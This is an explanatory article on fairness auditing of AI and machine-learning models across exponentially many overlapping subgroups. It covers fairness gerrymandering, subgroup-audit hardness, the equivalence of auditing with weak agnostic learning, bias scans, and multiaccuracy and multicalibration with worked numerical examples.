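# Auditing AI models across exponentially many overlapping groups of users

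## Why checking one attribute at a time is not enough

A fairness audit tests whether a model treats some groups worse than others. The model may sort loan applications, score defendants for their risk of reoffending or answer questions as a chatbot. Auditors usually check one attribute at a time. For example, they compare how often men and women get the favourable decision, then do the same for race and for age. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that most fairness benchmarks for large language models still work this way.

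Checking one attribute at a time can miss unfair treatment of people who share a combination of attributes. A subgroup is any set of people who share one or more attributes: women, women over 60, unmarried women over 60. Subgroups overlap, so each person belongs to a great many of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses an example with two attributes to show that checking each one separately can fail badly. Suppose that half of a population is black and half white, that half are men and half women, and that race and sex are independent. A classifier (a model that answers yes or no) accepts only black men and white women.

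| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks only the margins of this table finds equal acceptance rates for each race and each sex, even though the four cells are as unequal as possible. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour one party, though they stress that it can happen by accident. The same problem can affect errors. If merit is decided by a coin toss, independently of race and sex, the classifier's false positive and false negative rates are also equal for each race and each sex but differ as much as possible between combinations of the two.

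Milder versions occur in real data. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) used a measure based on the largest ratio between any two groups' chances of the same outcome. On records from COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, that ratio was about 1.1 across races and 2.5 across genders, but 3.7 across combinations of the two. On US census income data, no single attribute gave a ratio above 2.8, but race, gender and nationality together gave 7.2. Some of this rise is arithmetic, because the rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for black women, white women and so on, and cannot be more extreme than the most extreme of them. Chance fluctuation in small groups adds more. Still, an auditor who checked only single attributes would have reported the smaller ratios.

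Evidence on language models is patchier, partly because studies often collect data on combinations of attributes but report results only for each attribute separately. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) had fourteen models screen fictitious job candidates whose names signalled both race and gender. For GPT-5.4-mini, it found a race gap of 0.14 percentage points and a gender gap of 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. That is reassuring about each attribute, but the classifier in the table above would pass the same two checks. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), another study of résumé screening, did test combinations and found that for Gemini, the effect of race depended on gender in some jobs. This is only weak evidence, because the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.04 and the study ran many tests.

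Zhang and colleagues took existing test items about one attribute and added a second. On items about gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score for recognising biased statements was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.35 when the people in the items were described as white and rose to 0.64 when they were described as black. Adding a second attribute also often changed the ranking of the ten models. The items are synthetic, so the study tests how stable benchmark results are and doesn't measure how real users fare.

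### Counting the subgroups

With d yes/no attributes, there are 2ᵈ complete profiles, which specify every attribute. Twenty attributes give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 complete profiles. But an auditor also cares about broader groups, such as women over 60, that leave the other eighteen attributes open. Each attribute can then be yes, no or unspecified, which gives 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 groups, including the one that specifies nothing and contains everyone. Foulds and colleagues count the groups that specify at least one attribute. For p attributes with K values each, their sum equals (K + 1)ᵖ − 1.

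Even six attributes can define thousands of groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a European case with three yes/no attributes, a three-valued gender attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. These combine into 2,592 complete profiles, without including age. Counting groups that leave some attributes unspecified raises the total to about 14,000.

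Some audits cover few enough groups to list individually. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, which must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Foulds and colleagues argue that auditing two or three attributes together, which produces between four and thirty-two groups, already improves on the usual practice and often leaves enough data in each group. The exponential problem arises when the auditor does not know beforehand which few attributes matter.

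If every complete profile has exactly the same acceptance rate, so does every coarser subgroup, because its rate is an average of theirs. Foulds and colleagues prove a version of this for their ratio measure, showing that a bound that holds for all complete profiles also holds for all coarser groups. But an auditor can only estimate the rates, and a gap too small to detect in any one profile may be clear in a coarser group. Auditors therefore need to check the coarser groups too, even though this means more checks. Suppose a thousand profiles have a hundred people each, and each profile's acceptance rate is five percentage points below average. In any one profile, that gap is about the size of ordinary sampling error. In the subgroup that combines all 100,000 people, the same gap is much larger than sampling error.

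### Choosing a group family in advance

Checking fairness across millions of subgroups is useful, but no imperfect model could pass a test that required fairness for every conceivable set of people. Kearns and colleagues point out that one can always collect, after the fact, exactly the people the model got wrong and call the model unfair to them, because its error rate on that set is 100%. This is true of every model that makes mistakes, so it is not informative about any of them.

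Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) make the same point about prediction in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Protecting every subpopulation would require essentially perfect predictions, which no learner can produce from a limited sample. They imagine an auditor who finds, after the outcomes are known, a group of people who did better than the model predicted. The model may have missed signs of their promise, or they may have been lucky. To tell these apart, they ask whether anyone could have efficiently identified the group from the data available at the time. If so, the model should have got its predictions for that group right.

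The auditor therefore chooses a group family, the full collection of subgroups that the audit covers, before looking at the results. A rule usually defines the family, since a list would be too long. For example, the rule "every combination of up to four attributes" yields 87,440 subgroups from twenty yes/no attributes, instead of 3.5 billion. Another possible rule is "every group that a small decision tree can describe", where a decision tree is a short sequence of yes/no questions. A richer family gives a stronger guarantee but makes the audit harder.

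Choosing which groups to audit is partly a moral decision, which the mathematics does not settle. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that nobody has said where to stop combining attributes, and notes that six religions, seven races, twenty countries of origin and three sexual orientations already produce 2,520 combinations. The objection is fair, because a limit of four attributes is chosen for convenience, and a model that mistreats only people with a particular combination of five can pass. But an auditor who declares the limit, rather than picking groups after seeing the results, at least lets others see what the audit left out.

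### The basic measures

Four quantities recur in everything that follows.

- Group mass is the share of the population that belongs to a subgroup. In the two-attribute example, black women have a group mass of 0.25.
- Statistical parity requires a decision to be equally frequent in every subgroup. If a lender approves 40% of all applicants, it should approve 40% of women over 60.
- The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that the model marks as positive. If a fraud detector flags 8 of every 100 honest claimants, its false positive rate is 8%.
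- Calibration means that among cases with score v, a fraction v turn out positive. Of the borrowers to whom a model gives a 0.7 chance of repaying, 70% should repay.

Small deviations are inevitable, so an audit needs a tolerance. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's mass by the gap between its rate and the overall rate, and call the model unfair if the product exceeds a threshold γ for any subgroup in the family. For black women in the example, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For false positive rates, the mass counts only subgroup members whose true label is negative. A subgroup that an audit returns as evidence of a failure is called a violating group.

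This weighting has drawn heavy criticism because, with γ = 0.01, any subgroup below 1% of the population passes automatically, even if the model is wrong about every one of its members. Himmelreich and colleagues consider this a lower standard of fairness for the very people fairness is meant to protect, and Foulds and colleagues object on similar grounds. Kearns and colleagues reply that the weight is statistically necessary because nobody can reliably estimate rates for tiny groups. Removing the weight would not supply the missing data, but a pass under this definition gives almost no information about small minorities, and an auditor should not imply otherwise. New York's rules make a similar but cruder compromise by letting an auditor leave out a category with less than 2% of the data, with a written justification.

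### What an auditor can see

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) sorts outside audits by how much access the auditor gets. Auditors with little access see only summary tables. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's algorithm for detecting childcare-allowance fraud, but had only counts of right and wrong decisions by gender. Those counts later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. They could not have exposed gerrymandering, though, because a table split only by gender doesn't show results for combinations of gender and other attributes.

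Individual records are far more useful, since the auditor can regroup people at will. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS used such records, which included the model's outputs and what the defendants did afterward. The theory of Kearns and colleagues assumes that the auditor has much the same data, with each person's protected attributes, the decision and the true outcome. The auditor does not need to see the model's other inputs, or even know that they exist. Sometimes auditors cannot access the model. The French non-profit La Quadrature du Net rebuilt a model for detecting family-allowance fraud from what it knew of the design and tested the replica on simulated people.

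Auditors of commercial language models can often only send queries and read the answers. This helps with subgroup audits, because an auditor who invents the user profiles can create as many disabled black women over 60 as the budget allows, whereas recorded data may contain three. But the results then describe the invented population rather than real users. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, stress that queries must be both numerous and representative. In their simulation, twenty honest auditors each received a very lopsided share of a set of online comments. The auditors' estimates of the same model's parity gap spread over most of the possible range, and many had the wrong sign.

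Each answer also reveals more to some auditors than to others. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes auditors who see only the decision from those who see the score behind it, or the raw numbers from which the model computes that score.

An auditor can check statistical parity without knowing the true outcomes, but needs them to check false positive rates and calibration. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on private auditing, calls access to true labels "a strong assumption". True outcomes are often expensive to establish, and sometimes they don't exist, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

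### Computation, data and the choice of measure

Three difficulties follow, and it helps to keep them apart, because progress on one does little for the others.

Checking every subgroup can take too much computation. Each check means computing only one rate, so a fast computer could get through 3.5 billion subgroups given enough time, but forty attributes would give about 12 billion billion. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method works in every case for some natural families of groups. Practical audits therefore search the subgroups by training a second model to predict the first model's decisions from people's attributes.

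Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor could still have too little data. With twenty attributes, a sample of a million people contains on average one person per complete profile, and the model's accuracy on a group of one is either 0% or 100%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that chance fluctuations can look like bias and that real disparities can go unnoticed. Comparisons between two large groups can also mislead. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues with a true gap of seven points between black and white defendants, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in a quarter of the samples of 500 people. However, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of subgroups, at least when the audit weights each group by its share of the population.

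Even with more computing power and data, an auditor still has to choose what to measure. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The mayor of A still complains that her city's dry days were given an 80% chance of rain, while equally dry days in B were given 20%, although nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) states more generally that when the true rates differ between groups, statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration cannot all hold at once, so an auditor has to decide which violations count as failures.

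An auditor of a chatbot must decide what counts as an error before comparing error rates across subgroups. A refusal is a yes/no event, so an auditor can compare how often different subgroups receive one, but someone must judge that the request was harmless before calling the refusal a mistake. A condescending tone has no true outcome, so a score for it can't be calibrated against one.

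## Finding a badly treated subgroup by learning to predict the model's decisions

Kearns and colleagues explain why an auditor can find a badly treated subgroup by training a second model to predict the first model's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. The second model can beat chance only if the decisions are related to those attributes. If it does, the people it predicts will be accepted, or those it predicts will be rejected, form a subgroup that the first model treats differently from everyone else.

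### Group mass times the gap

In symbols, with α(g) for the mass of a subgroup g and β(g) for its gap from the overall acceptance rate, a model passes the audit if

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ for every subgroup g in the family.

The product of a subgroup's share of the population and its gap from the overall acceptance rate shows how many decisions the gap affects. In a population of 10,000, a product of 0.01 means that the subgroup received 100 more acceptances, or 100 fewer, than it would have at the overall rate. A small subgroup can therefore score as high as a much larger one if its gap is wider. A follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of a 26-point gap in a tenth of the population, which has a product of 0.026. A gap of 5.2 points in half the population would score the same.

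*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that the subgroup with the largest product is also the one whose share of the accepted people differs most from its share of the rejected people (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026).

The formula includes a subgroup's mass because sampling error is larger for small subgroups. In a sample of 10,000, a subgroup with 1% of the population has about 100 members, so the standard error of its acceptance rate can be as large as five percentage points. Multiplying by the mass shrinks that error to 0.0005. For a subgroup of any size, the standard error of the product in this sample is at most about 0.005, so a single threshold works for all of them. Weighting by mass lets Kearns and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the estimates are accurate for every subgroup in a suitable family at once.

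Foulds and colleagues illustrate how an audit can miss unfair treatment of a small minority, using a model that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The audit multiplies the minority's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The product is 0.175 if the minority is half the population, 0.063 if it is a tenth, and about 0.007 if it is 1%. In the last case the model passes at γ = 0.01, although members of the minority still have a 10% chance of acceptance.

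Himmelreich and colleagues add that the condition discourages auditors from collecting data. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a minority. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the accuracy gap times the minority's share is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the auditor gathers more records until the minority makes up 20%, and the overall accuracy stays the same, the product rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the model now fails even though it is no worse than before. The objection applies to anyone who treats a data set as if it were the population, as Kearns and colleagues do in their experiments. But their definition refers to the minority's share of the population, which extra records don't change. An auditor can avoid the problem by taking that share from a census and using the new records only to estimate the model's accuracy on the minority.

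### From a violating group to a prediction, and back

Learning theorists call the prediction task weak agnostic learning. The learner receives examples with yes/no labels and a class of rules for predicting the labels. If some rule in the class is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε, the learner must find a rule in the class that is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε. The task is "weak" because beating chance is enough, and "agnostic" because the learner assumes nothing about how the labels arose.

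In an audit, the examples are people described by their protected attributes, the labels are the model's decisions, and the rules are the subgroups. For example, the rule "black man" predicts acceptance for black men and rejection for everyone else. The proof that auditing and learning are equivalent has two steps, both easiest to follow when the model accepts exactly half of the population.

The first step goes from a violating group to a prediction. Take a subgroup with mass α and acceptance rate 1/2 + β, and predict acceptance for its members and rejection for everyone else. The prediction is right for a fraction 1/2 + β of the members. Since the overall rate is one half, the other people's acceptance rate must be below one half, by αβ/(1 − α), so the prediction is right for a fraction 1/2 + αβ/(1 − α) of them. Weighting the two fractions by the sizes of the groups gives

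α(1/2 + β) + (1 − α)(1/2 + αβ/(1 − α)) = 1/2 + 2αβ.

If the subgroup's rate is below one half, the opposite rule works, predicting rejection for members and acceptance for everyone else. Either way, a violating group predicts the decisions better than chance. Kearns and colleagues prove a looser version, with αβ in place of 2αβ. The exact figure of 2αβ follows from an identity that holds for any overall rate, which Hsu, Huang and Juba prove in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024).

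The second step goes from a prediction to a violating group. Suppose a rule is right with probability 1/2 + γ. Its advantage over chance, γ, is the sum of two parts:

- the share of people for whom it predicts acceptance, times the amount by which their acceptance rate exceeds one half;
- the share for whom it predicts rejection, times the amount by which their acceptance rate falls short of one half.

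At least one part must be γ/2 or more. Each part is a subgroup's mass times its gap, so this product is at least γ/2 for either the people the rule selects or the people it leaves out.

Together, the two steps let an auditor use any efficient learner to find violating groups, and let a learner use any efficient auditing method to find good rules. Kearns and colleagues prove that if a learner finds a rule with advantage γ − ε whenever one with advantage γ exists, an auditor can use it to find a subgroup with product (γ − ε)/2 whenever one with product γ exists. They assume that the complement of every subgroup in the family is also in the family. This assumption is mild, because an auditor can get the same effect by swapping the labels "accept" and "reject" and running the learner again.

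The assumption that the model accepts half of the population matters more. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants overall but only 60% of a subgroup that makes up 10% of applicants, so that the subgroup's share times the gap in approval rates is 0.03. Predicting rejection for the subgroup and approval for everyone else is right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for predicting approval for everyone. A learner that maximises accuracy would therefore predict approval for everyone and miss the subgroup.

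There are at least two ways around this. One is to weight mistakes so that the approved applicants as a whole count as much as the rejected ones. The first rule then scores 67% and the second only 50%. Němeček and colleagues note that minimising this balanced error is equivalent to finding the worst subgroup. The other way, used by Hsu and colleagues, is to search one group size at a time. Among subgroups of the same size, the one that agrees with the decisions most often, or least often, has the largest gap, whatever the overall rate.

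### The two-attribute example

The classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts exactly half of the population, so the equivalence applies directly.

| Predict acceptance only for | Group mass | Gap | Product | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Black people | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Black men | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Black women | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 25% |
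| Black men and white women | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 100% |

The rule "black man" is wrong only about white women, so it is right 75% of the time, which matches the formula 1/2 + 2 × 1/8. The rule "black woman" is right only 25% of the time, so its negation is right 75%. The group in the last row has the largest product possible because it contains exactly the people the classifier accepts. This group is a union of two combinations, so an audit restricted to single combinations would not find it, although it would find black men.

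Whether the auditor finds anything depends on the learning method. Suppose the auditor fits a linear regression of the decision on race and sex, without an interaction term. Neither attribute is correlated with the decision, so in a perfectly balanced sample both coefficients are zero and the regression predicts 1/2 for everyone. The auditor sees no violation. After adding one variable, which is 1 for black men and 0 for everyone else, the regression fits perfectly:

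decision = 1 − black − man + 2 × (black and man).

In the first failure, least squares missed the violating group even though that group belongs to the family of subgroups a linear method is meant to search. A linear rule can pick out black men by giving one point for being black and one for being a man, then selecting everyone with two points. A decision tree that splits on one attribute at a time can fail in the same way if it stops when the first split brings no improvement.

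### How hard the search can be

Because auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent, results about the difficulty of one carry over to the other. Learning theorists had already shown that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case even for some simple classes of rules. This is where the hardness result of Kearns and colleagues comes from. It concerns polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and covers three kinds of group family:

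- conjunctions of yes/no attributes, such as "female and over 60 and unmarried";
- linear threshold functions, which give each attribute a weight and select everyone whose total exceeds a cut-off;
- polynomial threshold functions of bounded degree, which can also give weights to products of a limited number of attributes.

The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every population, but a particular data set may still be easy to audit. The equivalence holds separately for each population, so a method that predicts the decisions well on one lender's records can audit those records, even if it would fail elsewhere. Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks often learn accurate rules from real data, although the same worst-case results apply to them. Kearns and colleagues take this success as a reason to use such methods for audits.

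Auditing can be hard even when the population is very well behaved. Hsu and colleagues study people whose attributes are independent numbers drawn from a bell curve. They construct a model that uses secret weights to combine each person's attributes into a single number. The model divides the number line into narrow stripes and accepts people whose numbers fall in every other stripe, with a little noise. Some linear threshold groups then contain noticeably more accepted people than rejected ones, but the decisions look like coin tosses to an auditor who doesn't know the weights.

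Telling the two apart would require solving learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. If they are right, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to find a violating group in such cases, or even to determine whether one exists. A lender is unlikely to make decisions like this by accident, but a developer who wanted to hide a disparity could build a model that makes them.

Hsu and colleagues give a method that is guaranteed to find a nearly worst-treated subgroup within one narrow family. The population's attributes must follow a bell curve, and each subgroup must be a linear threshold group containing exactly half of the population. The running time is polynomial for any fixed accuracy but rises steeply as the auditor demands more accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover attributes such as race and sex, which don't follow bell curves, or minorities, which make up less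 than half of the population.

### A failed search does not prove fairness

However hard it was to find a violating group, anyone with the records can check it by computing its mass and its acceptance rate. This check is best done on data that the search did not use, because a search tends to pick groups whose gaps look larger by chance than they really are.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the method may have missed a group, as the regression did in the two-attribute example. In their follow-up study, Kearns and colleagues treat the unfairness their regression-based auditor detects as a lower bound, and warn that a model may look fairer than it is. They also compared this auditor with a brute-force search, but they had to limit the protected attributes to two to make that search feasible.

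Němeček and colleagues tested how much the regression method misses on larger problems. They used mixed-integer optimisation, in which a solver chooses values for yes/no variables subject to linear constraints. Here the variables determine which attribute values belong in the subgroup's description. Given enough time, the solver can find the worst subgroup in the sample and prove that no other is worse.

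The experiments used samples of 50,000 people from five sets of Californian census records, with between about 1,200 and 56 million conjunctions to search. The "decisions" were recorded outcomes, such as a person's income bracket, so the experiments measured disparities in the data and not in a trained model. The solver found the worst conjunction in every data set, and it got the same results with a time limit of ten minutes.

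Němeček and colleagues also searched linear threshold groups, the family that Kearns and colleagues' GerryFair software uses. The solver consistently found subgroups with notably larger products than GerryFair did, though it ran out of time before proving that they were the worst. GerryFair could therefore label a data set fair at a threshold that a known subgroup violates.

The test also showed that conjunctions are easier to interpret. In data on travel times to work, the worst group defined by a conjunction was white women. The worst linear threshold group the solver found was defined by an inequality with eighteen coefficients, and it is hard to tell from the formula who belongs to it.

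An exact search comes closer to proving fairness, but only for the chosen family of groups and the sample at hand. Hsu and colleagues also doubt that a solver's failure to find a badly treated group proves that none exists, because commercial solvers get some of their speed from rounding and from shortcuts that can wrongly discard possibilities.

### Searching all possible subgroups

Two years before Kearns and colleagues, Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, proposed searching every subgroup that an auditor can describe by listing the permitted values of each attribute. An attribute with five values has 31 non-empty sets of values, so four such attributes give 31⁴ subgroups, or about 920,000.

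The bias scan method compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. It scores a subgroup by how much better the predictions fit the outcomes when the model's odds for that subgroup are multiplied by a constant. To find the highest score, it takes one attribute at a time, finds the best set of values for it while holding the others fixed, and repeats until the score stops rising. Each step is fast because sorting the values in the right order leaves only a few sets to try. The scan can still get stuck on a subgroup that can't be improved by changing any one attribute, so it restarts many times from random points, as *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) explains. If the scan finds nothing, a badly treated subgroup may therefore still exist, as it may when a regression fails to find one.

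Kearns and colleagues object that searching all possible subgroups creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. With so many candidates, some will look badly treated by chance. One of Zhang and Neill's findings illustrates this concern. In the COMPAS data, the scan picked out women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS risk scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. A model based on the scores and prior offences predicted that 38% of these 202 women would reoffend, but 21% did. There is no obvious reason to group those five scores together.

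Zhang and Neill anticipated the problem. They simulated outcomes for which the model's predictions were correct, repeated the whole search on each simulated data set, and counted how often chance alone produced a score as high as the real one. For the group of women, this happened in 3.5% of the simulations. In several other data sets, they held out half of the data, and the subgroups they had found were biased in the same direction in the held-out half, but by less. So the objection applies more to the size of the bias than to its existence. The remaining advantage of Kearns and colleagues' approach is that limiting the family of groups in advance gives a guarantee about how far sample estimates can be from the truth.

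### Training a fairer model against an auditor

A method for finding violating groups can also help train a model. Kearns and colleagues describe training as a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner chooses a classifier that makes few errors. The auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation and adds a penalty for it. The learner then chooses a new classifier, balancing errors against all the penalties so far, and the auditor searches again. In the two-attribute example, the auditor might first identify black women, whom the classifier never accepts. Accepting more of them could create a gap for another subgroup, which the auditor would look for in the next round.

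Each player's move is an ordinary learning problem in which some mistakes are penalized more than others. Kearns and colleagues prove that if both players could solve these problems perfectly, one version of the game would produce a nearly optimal model in polynomial time. It would make almost as few errors as the best fair model, and no subgroup's product would exceed γ by more than a small amount. For each decision, the model picks at random among the classifiers from different rounds, so two people with identical records can get different answers.

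The hardness results mean that perfect players aren't available in general, so in practice Kearns and colleagues use linear regression for both players. They also use a simpler version of the game, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. The learner then responds only to subgroups that the regression can find. If the classifier accepted only black men and white women, a regression without an interaction term would find nothing to penalise, and training would not change the classifier.

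Němeček and colleagues use their solver as the auditor instead and turn each violating subgroup it finds into a constraint on the classifier. Even with millions of subgroups, they never needed more than 47 constraints, because a classifier that treats the worst few dozen acceptably usually treats the rest acceptably too.

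## What multiaccuracy and multicalibration guarantee

The parity audits described so far compare a model's decisions across subgroups. If the model outputs probability scores and the auditor knows the actual outcomes, the auditor can also check whether the scores were accurate for each subgroup. Multiaccuracy requires the average score in each subgroup to match the average outcome, and multicalibration requires this match among the members of each subgroup who received the same score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced both requirements. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, used the weaker requirement to develop a method for repairing a model without access to its inner workings.

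Let p(x) be the score a model gives person x, and let y be the outcome, 1 if positive and 0 if negative. Let p*(x) be the true probability of a positive outcome, given everything the data record about x. Nobody can observe p*(x), because each person has only one outcome. But in a large group the average outcome is close to the average true probability, so an auditor can estimate how far off the group's scores are on average.

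### Right on average and right at every score

A score is multiaccurate with tolerance α if, for every subgroup S in the family,

−α ≤ (mean score in S) − (mean outcome in S) ≤ α.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply this guarantee only to subgroups above a minimum mass, γ. Kim and colleagues instead multiply each subgroup's error by its mass, as Kearns and colleagues do with gaps in decision rates. Neither version protects very small groups.

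Multicalibration applies the same test separately at each score. For every subgroup S in the family and every score v,

−α ≤ v − (mean outcome among members of S with score v) ≤ α.

Real models rarely give many people exactly the same score, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues group scores into narrow bands. For each subgroup, they skip any band that contains too few of its members. The skipped bands together hold at most a fraction α of the subgroup.

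Suppose a subgroup has 200 people. Half of them score 0.2, and 40 of these 100 turn out positive. The other half score 0.8, and 60 of these 100 turn out positive. The mean score and the mean outcome are both 0.5, so the scores satisfy multiaccuracy on this subgroup with no error. They fail multicalibration at both values, because they rank the two halves correctly but exaggerate the difference between their positive rates, which are 40% and 60% rather than 20% and 80%.

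Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which everyone in a subgroup has a 50% chance of a positive outcome, but the model scores half of them 1 and the other half 0. The average score is correct, but the model treats people with the same chance as either certain successes or certain failures.

Calibration without subgroups is also a weak guarantee. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a model is calibrated if it predicts the overall mean for everyone. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a lender who gives everyone in a disadvantaged community a score of 0.5, when half are certain to repay and half are certain not to. The scores are calibrated for the community, but the members who would repay are denied loans. Multicalibration forbids this only if the family contains a subgroup in which those members are over-represented.

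### Two requirements in between

Multicalibration is hard to achieve, so researchers have looked for less demanding requirements that keep some of its benefits. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu et al., 2022) proposed calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines multiaccuracy for every subgroup with calibration in the population as a whole. A model can meet both conditions and still be miscalibrated within the subgroup of 200 if the rest of the population has the opposite errors.

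| | Score 0.2 | Score 0.8 | Mean score | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 40 of 100 positive | 60 of 100 positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone else | 0 of 100 positive | 100 of 100 positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole population | 40 of 200 positive | 160 of 200 positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, 20% of the people who scored 0.2 were positive, as were 80% of those who scored 0.8. The score is multiaccurate for both groups and calibrated overall, but not within either group.

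Even so, calibration in the whole population adds a lot to multiaccuracy. Suppose half of a population belongs to group A, where 75% are positive, and half to group B, where 25% are. The rule "positive if in A" is right 75% of the time. Now consider these scores:

- Half of A score 1, and half of those people are positive. The rest of A score 0.5, and all of them are positive.
- Half of B score 0, and half of those people are positive. The rest of B score 0.5, and none of them are positive.

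The mean scores are 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B, as multiaccuracy requires. But half of the people at each of the three scores are positive, so someone who sees only the score learns nothing about the outcome. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* that this can happen for a wide range of group families. They also show that rounding a multiaccurate score, which means predicting "positive" whenever it exceeds 0.5, is guaranteed to beat chance only if some rule in the family is right more than 75% of the time. If the best rule is right 90% of the time, the rounded score is right at least 80% of the time. If the score is also calibrated overall, the rounded score does at least as well as the best rule.

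Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, took another route. They start from a general condition with a weight w that depends on the score. For every subgroup in the family, the population mean of

c(x) × w(p(x)) × (y − p(x))

must lie between −α and α, where c(x) is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. If w is always 1, this is multiaccuracy. If w is 1 in a single score band and 0 elsewhere, and the condition must hold for every band, it is multicalibration. Degree-k multicalibration lies in between and uses the weights 1, p, p² and so on up to pᵏ⁻¹.

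Degree two adds only one condition to multiaccuracy, but the subgroup of 200 violates it. Weighting each error by its score gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the lower half and 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 for the upper half. The mean is −0.06, but the condition requires a mean close to zero.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that when the degree-two condition holds exactly, scores within a subgroup vary no more than the true probabilities do. In the example, suppose everyone in the lower half has a true probability of 0.4 and everyone in the upper half 0.6. The variance of the true probabilities is then 0.01, while the variance of the scores is 0.09. The condition therefore rules out this kind of overconfidence, which calibrated multiaccuracy allows. But it does not guarantee calibration, because with three or more score levels the errors can cancel in both averages.

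### Correcting a score until it passes

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a multicalibrated score always exists and give an algorithm for finding one. The following description of the algorithm ignores sampling error.

1. Start with any score, for example 0.5 for everyone.
2. Find a subgroup in the family and a score band for which the mean score and the mean outcome differ by more than α.
3. Shift the scores of those people by the difference, and cut off any score that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
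4. Repeat until step 2 finds nothing.

For multiaccuracy, the algorithm shifts the scores of whole subgroups without dividing them into score bands. In the subgroup of 200, the multicalibration version raises the 0.2 scores to 0.4 and lowers the 0.8 scores to 0.6.

The corrections eventually stop, even though subgroups overlap and one correction can undo another. For example, raising the scores of women may spoil those of people over 60, and correcting the over-60s may spoil those of women again. The proof tracks the mean squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities. Nobody can compute this distance, but it falls with every correction.

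Let B be the set of people whose scores the algorithm is about to shift, m the mass of B, and δ the mean of p* − p over B. The squared distance of each person in B changes from (p* − p)² to (p* − p − δ)². It therefore falls by

2δ(p* − p) − δ².

The mean of p* − p over B is δ, so the mean of this expression over B is 2δ² − δ² = δ². Scores outside B don't change, so the distance for the whole population falls by mδ². The algorithm makes a correction only when the error exceeds α, so each correction lowers the distance by more than mα². Raising scores below 0 to 0 and lowering scores above 1 to 1 brings them closer to the true probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1.

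If everyone's score starts at 0.5, the distance is at most 0.25, and it cannot fall below zero. The number of corrections is therefore at most 0.25/(mα²), where m is now the mass of the smallest set the algorithm may correct. With α = 0.1 and subgroups of at least 10% of the population, multiaccuracy takes at most 250 corrections. Multicalibration works on much smaller sets. If the algorithm uses ten score bands and skips any band with less than 1% of a subgroup, the limit is 25,000. When the algorithm has to estimate the errors from data, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can guarantee only a sixteenth of this progress per correction. These limits don't depend on the number of subgroups, so they are the same for billions of subgroups as for a hundred.

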